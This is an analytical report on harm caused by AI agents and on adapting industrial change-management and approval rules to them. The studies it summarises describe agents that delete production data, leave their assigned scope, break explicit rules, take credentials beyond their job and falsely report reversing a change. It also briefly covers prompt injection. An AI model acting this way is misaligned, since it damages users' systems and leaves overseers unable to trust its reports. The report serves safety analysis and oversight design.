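Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe their ROGUE-AI project in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They searched for public reports of agents that had done harm or helped an attacker, and collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. After checking these against the most detailed source available, they kept 199 in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. AI models did most of the searching and labelling. One of the researchers read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the models on the root cause of each.

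The largest cause, with 82 incidents, is "untrusted instruction". An agent reads a web page, email or document and obeys an instruction that somebody has planted there, a trick known as prompt injection. But 89 of the 199 incidents are attacks that researchers staged on real products to show that they would work. Only 72 did harm in the wild, and the causes of these look quite different:

| Root cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
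|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority: a high-impact step that a human process would have held for approval | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach: the agent left its assigned scope | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target: wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard: the agent broke an explicit rule | 8 | 7 |
| Others | 30 | 9 |

Of the 72 cases, 62 involved no attacker. The most common harm was lost data, in 32 cases. In one of the wrong-target cases, Anthropic's Claude Code ran "terraform destroy" and removed the production system of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. Terraform creates and removes cloud resources, and it keeps a file listing the resources it manages. The command removes everything on that list, so if the list is wrong, it can delete the wrong resources.

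Only two of the 199 incidents involved agents assigned to cloud operations. Coding agents caused 21 of the 25 wrong-target cases, so a company that supervises only the agents assigned to its running systems would miss most of them.

Users of coding tools also report problems in public GitHub issues. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code*, started with 16,586 such issues about 13 AI models and tools. Three language models voted on which ones concerned safety during normal use, which left 789, and human readers confirmed 547. They rated the severity of 326 of these (60%) as high or critical. "High" includes damage that people could repair with a lot of work.

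One issue can have several labels. The most frequent were breaking a user's constraint or instruction (221), destructive operations such as deleting files (134) and bypassing access controls (100). More than 65% of the failures occurred during bug fixing or setup and configuration. In one failure, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month without checking how much data there was. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400, which should have been about $30.

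### What happens in ordinary use

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for moments when developers objected to something an agent had done. They analysed 20,574 sessions of everyday work from 1,639 code projects whose developers had published their logs. A language model found 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

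In 90.5% of these episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% damaged the system in ways that were easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse, roughly one for every 1,900 sessions. In these, agents finalised a release without confirmation, rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work, or replaced core software packages with older versions. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project.

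The figure of 11 is rough. Severity was the hardest thing to label, and the model that labeled it agreed with the experts on only 64% of a test sample. The study also misses problems that the developer didn't notice or fixed without comment. The $2,400 database would not have appeared in it, because nobody complained during the session.

Developers were also watching the agents, and 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution were resolved only after the developer pushed back. Tang and colleagues conclude that the low rate of damage depends on this supervision and may not last as agents work alone for longer. Their data give this some support. About 39% of the damage reached the wider project or external systems in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger jobs, compared with about 14% in code editors, where people work more closely with the agent.

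### Vague instructions and hidden hazards

Unlike logs and complaints, an experiment lets researchers control what the agent knows. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 simulated operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. Each task had 32 versions of its instruction, 2,208 in all, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or production system. The agents ran without human approval. A script then compared the system before and after to check whether the agent had touched the wrong object or gone further than necessary.

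Five combinations of model and software did one or the other in 27% to 46% of all runs. (The paper's abstract gives 56% to 68%, but that range excludes runs in which the agent did nothing.) How the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. When it used a phrase like "the old one", which could fit several objects, that fell to 9%. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%).

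Agents exceeded their scope more often on tasks involving running systems. They did so in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14% on tasks like managing a project's to-do list. Ji and colleagues attribute this to shared controls, where an edit intended for one service changes the behaviour of others. Two of the three models tested were small, inexpensive versions, so stronger ones may do better.

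Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of their incidents as simulations, each with a twin that lacked the alleged cause. One simulation is based on a deletion by the company Replit's coding agent. In it, the user reports a broken search page. The project's notes mention that its tests use the live database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair erases 1,206 live records. In the twin, the tests use a temporary database. Across all the simulations, five current models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the alleged cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was removed.

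This is good evidence that the hazards cause the harm, but the simulations can't reconstruct every incident. The simulated version of the Kiro deletion caused no harm in 30 repeated sessions. Wang and colleagues point out that reports of such deletions contain little about what led up to them, so the simulation has to be based partly on guesses. Their headline reproduction rate of 89% counts any simulation in which at least one session did harm, and for many of them this happened only with older or weaker models or after adjustments.

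The most useful results are about why agents took the harmful step. In 64 of the 164 harmful sessions by two of the models, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, but its own text never named the hazard beforehand. On the simulations that each model failed most often, repeating the user's rule still left harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. A note naming the hazard and its consequence, such as the loss of the live database, cut this to one session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other models improved less, and the worst still caused harm in 62% of sessions.

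### Why the figures disagree

| Study | Where the cases come from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published incidents, including staged attacks | 72 of 199 did real-world harm |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Complaints about coding tools | 326 of 547 failures high or critical |
| Tang and colleagues | Ordinary coding sessions | 11 of 16,118 episodes hard to reverse |
| Ji and colleagues | Test instructions, mostly vague | Agents overstepped in 27–46% of runs |

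The second and third rows could both be accurate, despite appearing to conflict. Suppose agents make 100,000 mistakes, of which 100 are severe. If people report half of the severe ones and one in 2,000 of the rest, the public record will contain 50 severe mistakes and about 50 minor ones. About half of the recorded mistakes would then be severe, although the true share is one in a thousand. The two studies also define severity differently, which widens the gap between their results.

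The experiments have a different bias, because the researchers choose how often the hazard appears. Three-quarters of the instructions that Ji and colleagues used left the target at least partly unclear. An operations team would do better than their average if it always named the exact server, and worse if it wrote instructions like "clean up the old stuff". None of the four figures measures the chance that an agent's next change to a running system will cause an outage. The data from ordinary sessions come closest, but those sessions are mostly people writing software, often in projects with no customers to disrupt.

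None of the studies compares agents with people doing the same work. The control groups in ROGUE-AI are agents in a safer environment. The argument between Amazon and its critics therefore remains unresolved. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools, which may be true, but it gave no figures. People make the same kind of mistake. An engineer at GitLab deleted the company's production database in 2017, and Ji and colleagues modelled some of their tasks on that incident. Ji and colleagues could presumably give the same instructions to experienced engineers on the same simulated systems and see how many ask which "old one" they should delete. Agents that were as careful as people with each change would still cause more accidents in total if they made many more changes.

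### How the causes compare with plant accidents

Among the AI agent cases, the clearest match to the plant accidents is with the first of the five types of failure, a change that nobody recognised as a change. Running a project's tests looks like checking a repair, just as the bypass at Flixborough looked like plumbing. The hazard was often easy to find, as it was in the bellows guide that nobody at Nypro opened.

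Instructions also get lost. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant that was told only to suggest which emails to delete. When its working memory filled up, it condensed the conversation, lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. Part of an instruction was similarly lost at CONDEA Vista, where the night shift received a note about steam that left out the words "short burst".

Inadequate tests are another recurring problem. In another of the simulations, an agent had to reorganise files that Apple's iCloud had moved online, leaving empty placeholders on the computer. Two commercial agents, in all six of their sessions, copied the placeholders, confirmed that the copies matched and deleted the originals. The check passed but, like the leak test at Flixborough, did not reveal the danger.

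The comparison with Nypro is weaker for effects that nobody calculated, because the agents at fault mostly needed to look something up, such as the price of a database or the environment a volume belonged to, rather than do difficult engineering. The gap in expertise is almost the reverse of Nypro's. Its staff knew their plant well but didn't understand bellows, while a coding agent probably knows a lot about databases in general but may not know which one the customers are using.

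Agents are only partly free of the rush to restart production. GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, nearly always failed in simulations where the wording of the task put it under pressure. When Wang and colleagues removed that pressure from the wording, the model's rate of harm fell to 16%. A manager who tells an agent that a repair is urgent may recreate some of the conditions of April 1974.

Other causes have no real counterpart in the three plant accidents. Nobody at Flixborough, Equilon or CONDEA Vista looked for a key to equipment outside their job, as the agent at PocketOS did. Nobody obeyed a stranger's instruction hidden in a document either, although this has so far caused little of the reported real-world harm. Disobedience, the most common label in both the complaints and the ordinary sessions, has only a partial counterpart. The technicians at Flixborough departed from the written start-up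 method, but the other plant workers mostly had no rule to break.

False reporting is also new, at least compared with those three accidents. In 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that was told to add code to a live service without modifying anything already there. It changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had reversed the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there. A false report can mislead the next reviewer just as a wrong entry in a plant's process safety information can. Outdated documents can also mislead. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* that an agent at Amazon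 drew inaccurate advice from an old wiki.

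## Deciding which agent actions need a review

Screening means deciding whether an action counts as a change and, if so, how much review it needs. The rest of MOC depends on this step. At Nypro, the work looked like plumbing, so nobody called an engineer. With agents, the decision comes up far more often, and a person or software may have only seconds to make it. The best-developed screening rules come from chemical plants, nuclear reactors and IT departments. They were written for human staff, so applying them to agents is an inference.

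### The same part, or one like it

To use the exemption for a replacement in kind, staff have to compare the new part with the design specification. A fitter can easily match a new valve to the one just removed instead, and so repeat any error an earlier fitter made. A part that fits may also be made of the wrong material, and OSHA advises employers to verify even gaskets, bolts and lubricants. If the specification itself is incomplete, giving a valve's size and pressure rating but not its metal, a brass valve satisfies it and nobody reviews the switch from steel.

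The American nuclear industry looks at function instead. *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), a final draft by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, gives the example of replacing the bolts that hold a rupture disk, a plate that bursts to relieve pressure. The new bolts are made of a different material and have fewer threads, but they are just as strong, so the disk still relieves at the same pressure and NEI counts them as equivalent. Under OSHA's definition, the new bolts need MOC if the specification names the old material. OSHA's test is stricter and creates some unnecessary paperwork, but a maintenance worker can apply it by reading the specification, while the nuclear test requires someone who knows what the bolts are for.

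Software makes both tests harder to apply. NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) warns that one digital device may not be equivalent to another, because its response time or failure modes may differ. An agent that replaces a crashed server with one built from the same written definition has probably made a replacement in kind. But if the definition specifies the "latest" version of some program, the new server may run different software even though nobody edited the definition.

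The exemption also covers only the part, not the work of installing it. Workers swapping even an identical valve have to isolate and open the line, and OSHA's guidance recommends a separate work permit system for jobs like that. An agent that deletes and rebuilds a cloud environment has no such permit system unless its operator has set one up, so for agents the test should probably also cover the time between deletion and rebuilding.

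Much of an operator's work involves no new parts. For this work, the Chemical Safety Board recommends written procedures with well-defined limits for the process variables in all common tasks, and training that teaches staff to recognize which deviations need a review. An operator can then see that 160°C is above a limit of 155°C without working out whether it is dangerous. Software can make the same comparison before every write action, but this only helps if someone has set a limit on the right variable. At Equilon, the sensors on the drum read low, so checking their readings against a maximum temperature would have flagged nothing.

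### The nuclear rule

The US rule 10 CFR 50.59 sets out which changes at licensed reactors need the regulator's approval first. The July 2026 text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a "design function", the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that it will work. Those functions appear in the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant and analyses how it would cope with accidents.

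The operator must obtain a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making any change that would:

1. increase the frequency of an accident analysed in the safety report by more than a minimal amount;
2. increase the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety by more than a minimal amount;
3. make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse;
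4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from those analysed;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from those analysed;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
8. depart from the methods of calculation that the safety report relies on.

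A change to the technical specifications, which are binding conditions in the licence, needs an amendment too.

According to NEI, an operator who calculates the frequency of an accident may treat an increase as not "more than minimal" if it is 10% or less, or if the accident stays rarer than about once in a million years. The operator also has to apply each criterion separately, and can't offset more frequent accidents by making them milder.

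Most proposals never reach these criteria, because staff first ask whether the change could harm a design function. NEI suggests asking whether the change reduces redundancy, turns an automatic feature into a manual one, or adds steps to a task that someone has to finish quickly.

In one of NEI's examples, a plant wants to move from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, so operators would make their mid-shift rounds every six hours instead of every four. The safety report assumes that an operator on those rounds would find a break in a high-pressure pipe within four hours, so the new rota needs a full evaluation. A manager drawing up the rota would have little reason to think about pipes, and would find the connection only by checking the safety report.

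Engineers at the plant should have judged a change safe before anyone applies 10 CFR 50.59, so a change that passes the screen has still had some kind of review. NEI describes the rule as a threshold for regulatory review, "not the final determination of safety". Anyone copying the scheme for agents could easily miss this and assume that a change needing no outside approval needs no checking.

Strict screening can also discourage useful changes. NEI says that before the NRC relaxed the rule in 1999, some operators had withdrawn beneficial changes rather than take them through the approval process. NEI is a trade association with an interest in looser rules, but its claim is plausible. People facing a slow review of an agent's work might also leave faults unrepaired.

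The NRC may relax its rules further. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators use calculated risk figures to show that an increase is minimal. It would also let them change their calculation methods without prior approval if they adopt an acceptable programme for validating those methods. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In late October, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that the first major reactor rule the NRC completed under the same executive order was a different one.

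Under the proposal on methods, the regulator would approve a method of checking once instead of approving each result. An operator could treat an agent the same way, but only with a validation programme that somebody outside the team had examined.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, sorts changes into three categories. A standard change is low-risk, well understood, fully documented and approved in advance. Staff assess the risk when they first define a type of standard change, and reassess it only if they alter how they carry it out. A normal change needs its own assessment and authorisation, at a level that depends on the risk. An emergency change must be made as soon as possible, for example to end an outage or close a security hole.

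The nuclear criteria are based on what a change could do. ITIL's are partly based on risk too, but they also depend on how familiar and how urgent the change is, and neither is a good guide to danger. Restarting one of two web servers is a routine change, but it causes an outage if the other server is already down. Relying on urgency also means that whoever declares the emergency gets the quicker review, and an agent that repairs faults will often be working from an alert marked urgent.

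However, 10 CFR 50.59 would be impractical for restarts that happen dozens of times a day, because an operator who makes a change under it without prior approval has to write an evaluation explaining why no approval was needed. People could combine the two schemes by using questions like the nuclear ones to decide which types of change qualify as standard, then attaching conditions, such as "the other server is healthy", for software to check every time.

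### Four kinds of agent action

For agents, these rules suggest sorting actions by what they affect: nothing, a value, a limit or piece of logic, or a protection.

For at least some agents, reads are the largest group of actions. Amazon's Kiro team has an agent that investigates alarms on the service behind its coding tool. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads and that the rest "can be gated". The agent has read-only access to AWS accounts. In one case, it posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and left the on-call engineer to decide what to do.

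That leaves about 31 calls in every 1,000 to screen, which seems manageable. However, this agent's job is to investigate, and one that carries out repairs would presumably make more writes. Some of this agent's writes also matter more than they appear to. It corrects documentation that has misled it, and in a chemical plant, management of change covers changes to procedures.

Somarouthu calls reads safe, which is mostly right. Under the nuclear rule, NEI exempts information gathering only if it doesn't intrude on the equipment, and a heavy query can slow a live database much as test equipment can disturb a pump. The agent at PocketOS also found its token by reading a file, so read-only access should exclude passwords and tokens.

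An adjustment within operating limits needs no review either, though the operator should log it. But many settings have no established limits. A cloud service may have only ever run on 3 to 12 servers because nobody has tried other numbers, which doesn't show that every number in that range is safe at every time of day. An agent's change to such a setting can't be treated as within limits until someone has shown what the safe range is.

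Changes to the system's limits or logic need a review. The logic is the set of rules for how the system responds, such as when to add a server or open a valve. Unlike a new setting, which affects the system immediately, a new rule may have no effect for months, until a situation it covers arises.

Changes that weaken a protection, such as an alarm, a backup or a restriction on permissions, should get the strictest review. Monitoring the system will not reveal a mistake in such a change, because the system usually runs just as well afterwards. It may even seem to run better because a noisy alarm has stopped. Changes to permissions need particular care because an agent that can widen its own permissions can also escape the rest of the screening.

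### Why small edits can matter more than large ones

The size of an agent's edit has little to do with its effect, so size is a poor basis for deciding which edits to review. NEI's digital guidance gives the example of adding or removing a dead band, a range around the target value in which a controller does nothing. The dead band may be a single number in a program. If the target is 18°C and someone adds a dead band of two degrees on either side, the temperature can drift to 20°C before the controller reacts.

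A large edit can be harmless. Suppose a safety report describes a reactor start-up in eight sequences. According to NEI, staff may combine all eight without a full evaluation if the method of starting the reactor stays the same, but dropping one requires an evaluation. Ranking these two edits by the number of lines changed would put them in the wrong order.

The effect of a change depends on what else relies on the changed component. NEI notes that adding heat to a heat exchanger with no safety role could leave the cooling system unable to cool equipment needed for safety. A reviewer who looked only at that heat exchanger would miss the problem.

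### Six actions on a cooling system

Suppose an agent controls the cooling water supply for a chemical reactor. The supply's operating limits are 12 to 20°C and 60 to 100 cubic metres an hour. One pump runs, and a spare starts automatically if it fails. An alarm sounds if the supply reaches 24°C. The numbers are invented, but the reasons in the table follow from the rules above.

| Action | Needs review? | Reason |
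|---|---|---|
| Reads a week of temperature records | No | It alters nothing, provided the query doesn't slow the controller |
| Lowers the water temperature from 18 to 16°C | No | It stays within the operating limits |
| Reloads the controller's program after a crash | No, if the copy is the approved version and the reactor stays cool meanwhile | It is a replacement in kind |
| Raises the upper temperature limit from 20 to 22°C | Yes | It alters an operating limit |
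| Replaces the live temperature reading with a ten-minute average | Yes | It alters the logic and delays the alarm |
| Starts the spare pump alongside the main one | Yes | It uses up a backup |

The averaging delays the alarm without changing its setting, though it looks like tidying up because it removes small jumps in the reading. Suppose the chiller fails and the water warms from 18°C by one degree a minute. The live reading reaches the alarm's 24°C setting after six minutes. The average lags five minutes behind, so the alarm sounds after 11 minutes, when the water is at 29°C.

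Starting the reactor's spare cooling pump needs a review, even though operators start pumps all the time and the temperature and flow stay within their limits. The agent starts the spare because scale has built up in the cooling jacket and one pump no longer provides enough cooling. But the plant's hazard analysis assumed that a spare would be available if the main pump failed. The reactor now needs both pumps, so losing either leaves it short of cooling. Asking NEI's question about redundancy would reveal this problem, while checking temperature and flow would not. If the reactor is already overheating, the agent should probably start the pump at once under an emergency procedure, and a person should then review how long the plant can run without a spare.

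### Who writes the categories and who applies them

The pump is easy to classify only because the example includes a hazard analysis that mentions the spare. Similarly, the nuclear rule relies on each plant having a safety report to check proposals against. Many cloud services probably have nothing comparable, so whoever writes the categories is working from memory. A team could start with a page or two listing what customers rely on and what each safeguard depends on, for example that last night's backup exists and that someone can restore it within an hour.

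The people who decide which changes need review can also have a conflict of interest. A reactor operator decides whether its own change needs approval, but the NRC wrote the criteria, and the operator must keep its written evaluations and report to the NRC at least every 24 months. In an IT department, the people who write the list of standard changes are often the ones who want the work done quickly. Agents can add to this problem. Somarouthu's agent drafts new playbooks, which engineers then review. If a playbook also stated which commands the agent could run without asking, the agent would be proposing its own exemptions.

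The evidence on letting agents classify their own actions is indirect but discouraging. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested were hardly more cautious when a mistake could spread. Nobody asked them to classify their actions first, and asking might have helped. But an agent that misunderstands what it is about to do will probably also misclassify it.

The alternative is a check outside the agent. Ji and colleagues built their test instructions around an access-control model from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which a decision depends on the requester, the action, the object and the environment. Software can often establish all four from the account and the command, so it can block a deletion on the live database regardless of the agent's own assessment. It would be less effective at catching the spare pump error, because "start pump 2" is a permitted action on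 a permitted object, and the software would also have to check whether pump 1 was already running.

An agent that has just read a pump's status and has a reason to increase the flow may be able to judge whether the change needs a review. A reasonable rule would use that judgment by letting the agent move an action into a stricter review category, but never into a looser one. Somebody should also check a sample of the actions classified as needing no review, because nobody else will look at them. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) similarly advises plants to document why they screened a change out.

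### When exempt actions combine

An agent can also make a reviewable change out of steps that are each exempt. In the cooling system, suppose the water may leave the reactor at no more than 30°C and the reactor gives off 900 kilowatts of heat. The amount of heat that the water can carry away depends on the flow multiplied by how much the water warms up:

| Water supply | Flow of 100 m³ an hour | Flow of 60 m³ an hour |
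|---|---|---|
| 16°C | 1,630 kW | 980 kW |
| 20°C | 1,160 kW | 700 kW |

The agent can warm the supply from 16°C to 20°C or cut the flow from full to 60, and the reactor will still have more cooling than it needs. If the agent does both, the reactor overheats, even though each value is within its limits.

Under NEI's grouping rule, staff should evaluate changes together if one makes another necessary or if they all address the same problem. For example, installing a bigger pump and supplying the extra cooling water it needs count as one change. They evaluate unrelated changes separately, even if they happen at the same time. For an agent, the natural group is the job, meaning all the write actions that serve one request. Software could hold these actions as a single proposal and screen their combined effect before the first one goes ahead.

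Grouping steps by job for review misses harmful combinations of steps from different jobs. One agent might warm the water to save electricity at the chiller while another cuts the flow to save electricity at the pump, and neither request would list the other change. Enforcing a minimum cooling capacity would stop whichever agent acted second.

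## Reviewing and approving a proposed change

Any action that screening doesn't exempt needs a review before an agent carries it out. In a plant, somebody writes a proposal that gives the technical basis for the change, engineers look for everything else it affects, a team analyses the hazards, and a person with enough authority approves or rejects the change. An agent can do much of the work before approval, and researchers have begun to test how well. Approval is harder to adapt, mainly because agents can write proposals much faster than people can read them.

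### The proposal and its technical basis

A plant engineer's proposal describes the change and explains why it should work. An agent's proposal needs more, because the reviewer can't assume that the agent looked at the right equipment or had permission to change it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sets out a suitable record for AI systems that advise plant operators. It contains the action with its exact settings, the suspected fault, the evidence and its sources, the checks already done, the system's authority and uncertainty, and how to undo the action if it goes wrong.

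Software then applies pass-or-fail checks to this record, covering the evidence, the authority, the plant's procedures and the consequences a simulator predicts. An action that fails one check is ineligible, even if it passes the others. This rule is sensible because a good diagnosis can make a bad action look convincing. Misra and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly recognizes that a reactor is losing its cooling, but recommends a step that relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late to help.

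An agent can answer "verify", "hold" or "escalate" instead of proposing a change, and one test case requires it to escalate because it lacks the authority to act. That authority can shrink during an incident, for example if sensors become unreliable, but the agent can't expand it by requesting more. The framework covers only two settings so far, a stirred reactor and a distillation column, and people have to write the rules for each new plant. It is a format for judging proposals, and nobody has yet shown that plants using it have fewer accidents.

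### Finding everything the change affects

The most informative public test of this step uses an ammonia plant that exists only on paper. In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) had AI agents design the plant as a set of linked files, including drawings, equipment lists, safety studies and cost estimates. A library of 466 rules checks whether the files are consistent. Schweidtmann then asked an agent to raise the finished design's output by 20%, from 1,500 to 1,800 tonnes a day, and to update the files to match as far as it could on a tight budget.

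Another agent session had listed 161 files that it expected the increase to affect. No engineer checked that list, so it is only a rough guide. The agent changed 128 of the 161 files in 49 minutes, for $8.55. It raised the feed flows, reran the simulation, and updated control settings, relief loads and costs. A check against the rules then found no errors and 252 warnings, down from 268 before the change.

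But the agent hadn't changed any pipes, and the equipment still had the dimensions of the 1,500-tonne plant. If 20% more fluid goes through the same pipe, it has to move 20% faster and loses roughly 44% more pressure to friction. By the agent's own calculation, 36 pipes now exceeded their design velocity. The rules all still passed because none of them compared a pipe's flow with its size.

The agent reported all this and warned that it would not trust its own cost figures. Its report made the problem clear, but a reviewer who looked only at the error count might have approved a plant too small for its flows. The checks did at least mark two earlier reviews as out of date.

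Automated searches like this one follow only the links that somebody has recorded. Even in the original design, the reformer furnace's heat duty was 68,616 kilowatts on its datasheet but 69,829 in the flowsheet, and no rule compared the two. An agent working on a cloud service would also need a record of which other services depend on each setting. Some dependencies, like the operators' start-up habits at Flixborough, may not be in any file.

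### The hazard analysis

For a complex change, a plant may carry out a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, the temperature rose or the flow stopped. For each case it records the causes, the consequences and the safeguards.

Schweidtmann's agents drafted a HAZOP for the ammonia plant, and parts of it look competent. In one entry, they consider a faulty temperature controller that overheats the furnace until a tube bursts. They don't count the controller's own alarm as a safeguard, since the alarm would fail along with the controller, and they recommend an independent trip. Every entry is still only a proposal because no HAZOP team has discussed it.

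Schweidtmann planted faults in the design to test how well the automated rules find dangerous mistakes. The rules caught all 19 faults that their author had written with the rules in mind. A separate agent session that couldn't see the rules then wrote 12 more. The rules identified only four of these, and for five others they flagged only that something had changed. One of those five was a relief valve set to open above the design pressure of the vessel it protects. The remaining three faults, including a valve altered to open on failure, produced no new findings.

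Twelve faults is a small sample, but the result is unsurprising, since people write rules for the mistakes they can think of. The result also supports Mundy's doubt about MOC, which is that a review can find only the hazards its participants know about. The rules are ordinary programs, so this experiment doesn't show how many of the faults an AI reviewer would have found.

Official advice for real plants is stricter. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies from six other countries, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, partly because a model can invent plausible but false data. The advice is voluntary. Accepting a HAZOP surely counts as making a safety decision, but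 the advice leaves open whether drafting one does.

### Approval and the limits of attention

The level of approval should match the risk. CISA and its partners mainly distinguish between AI that recommends actions and AI that takes them. A plant can put an AI system's recommendations through its existing change management process. If the AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice, so the agencies advise limiting direct control without human involvement. Where AI rewrites control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without leaving a permanent way back in, so an agent outside the network would have no way to write to it.

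Human approval takes time. Suppose a company's agents make 400 proposals a day, and a person needs 15 minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day, which would need about 17 people each reading carefully for six hours. If 95% of the proposals are pre-approved changes, 20 remain, and one person can review them in five hours.

| Proposals a day | Pre-approved | Left to review | At 15 minutes each | At one hour each |
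|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | None | 400 | 100 hours | 400 hours |
| 400 | 90% | 40 | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| 400 | 95% | 20 | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| 2,000 | 95% | 100 | 25 hours | 100 hours |

The last column is probably more realistic for the proposals that remain, because pre-approval removes the easy ones. Pre-approval also means that nobody reads the other 380. If the screening rules misclassify 1% of those, about four changes a day go ahead without the review they needed. If agents start making five times as many proposals, the company is back to 100 hours of reading.

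Another approach, recommended in paragraph 205 of the Flixborough Court's report, is for companies to design and run plants so that critical management decisions arise as rarely as possible, particularly decisions that set production against safety. This aims to reduce the number of dangerous choices, whereas pre-approval reduces the number of proposals that people read. In a cloud service, for example, a 48-hour delay before any disk is erased makes each deletion less critical, whoever approves it.

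There is little direct evidence on how well people review changes under this kind of load. The closest is *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority examined more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. The average firm made 35,000, or about 96 a day. Many firms sent major changes to a change advisory board, a committee that approves or rejects them. These boards approved over 90% of the changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Yet 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

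The FCA reasonably questioned whether the boards were an effective safeguard, but the figures don't prove that the boards approved changes without scrutiny. Staff may have withdrawn weak proposals before the meeting, and major changes are harder, so they could fail more often even after an excellent review. The FCA also suggested that many boards worked more like flight control, presumably coordinating changes more than judging them.

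AI has since added to the load. At Spotify, the number of code changes merged each month more than doubled with AI-assisted development, and the company responded by reviewing its quality controls and changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, among other things, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) describes teams elsewhere that report pressure on their reviews. Neither account shows whether a reviewer misses more in the fortieth proposal of the day than in the fourth. A company could find out by planting known faults among its own proposals, as Schweidtmann did with the ammonia plant.

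### The case against outside approval

Many software engineers would object that formal approval doesn't work. Their best evidence comes from DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that, in its 2019 research, approval by a board or a senior manager outside the team was associated with worse delivery performance. The research found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

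Heavy review could even cause failures by making teams save up their changes. Suppose a team finishes 10 changes a day and a board meets once a week. After a five-day week, 50 changes go live together. If the service breaks, any of the 50 could be the cause, as could a bad interaction between any of 1,225 pairs. A team that releases each change separately usually has only one change to investigate. DORA reports that its data supported this link between heavy approval, larger batches and more failures. The FCA likewise found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates.

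But these are correlations, and a company with fragile systems may create a board because it has more failures. DORA itself warns that organisations often add approvals after stability problems, which would make boards look less useful than they are. The FCA also found fewer incidents at firms whose change governance had been in place for more than a year, so formality doesn't always hurt.

DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, that automated tests catch what problems they can, and that teams flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. When an agent writes the change, it is less clear who counts as a colleague. The engineer who gave the agent its instructions is closer to an author than a reviewer, so a second person should probably approve the change.

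More recent DORA findings suggest that AI has not made releases more stable. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed people around the world in June and July 2025, before today's agents existed. Of the respondents, 95% relied on AI and 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated. RedMonk (2025) quotes the report's finding that AI adoption is "currently associated with increasing instability", although its link with throughput, the amount of software that teams deliver, had turned positive. The instability could mean that AI writes worse changes, or that teams now make changes faster than they can check them.

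DORA has said in 2026 that AI amplifies whatever an organisation already does. *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026) urges engineering leaders to move beyond bottlenecks such as code review. But *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), a podcast summary of DORA's May 2026 report, says AI makes existing problems worse without, among other things, strong reviews. Both could be right if a good review can also be fast.

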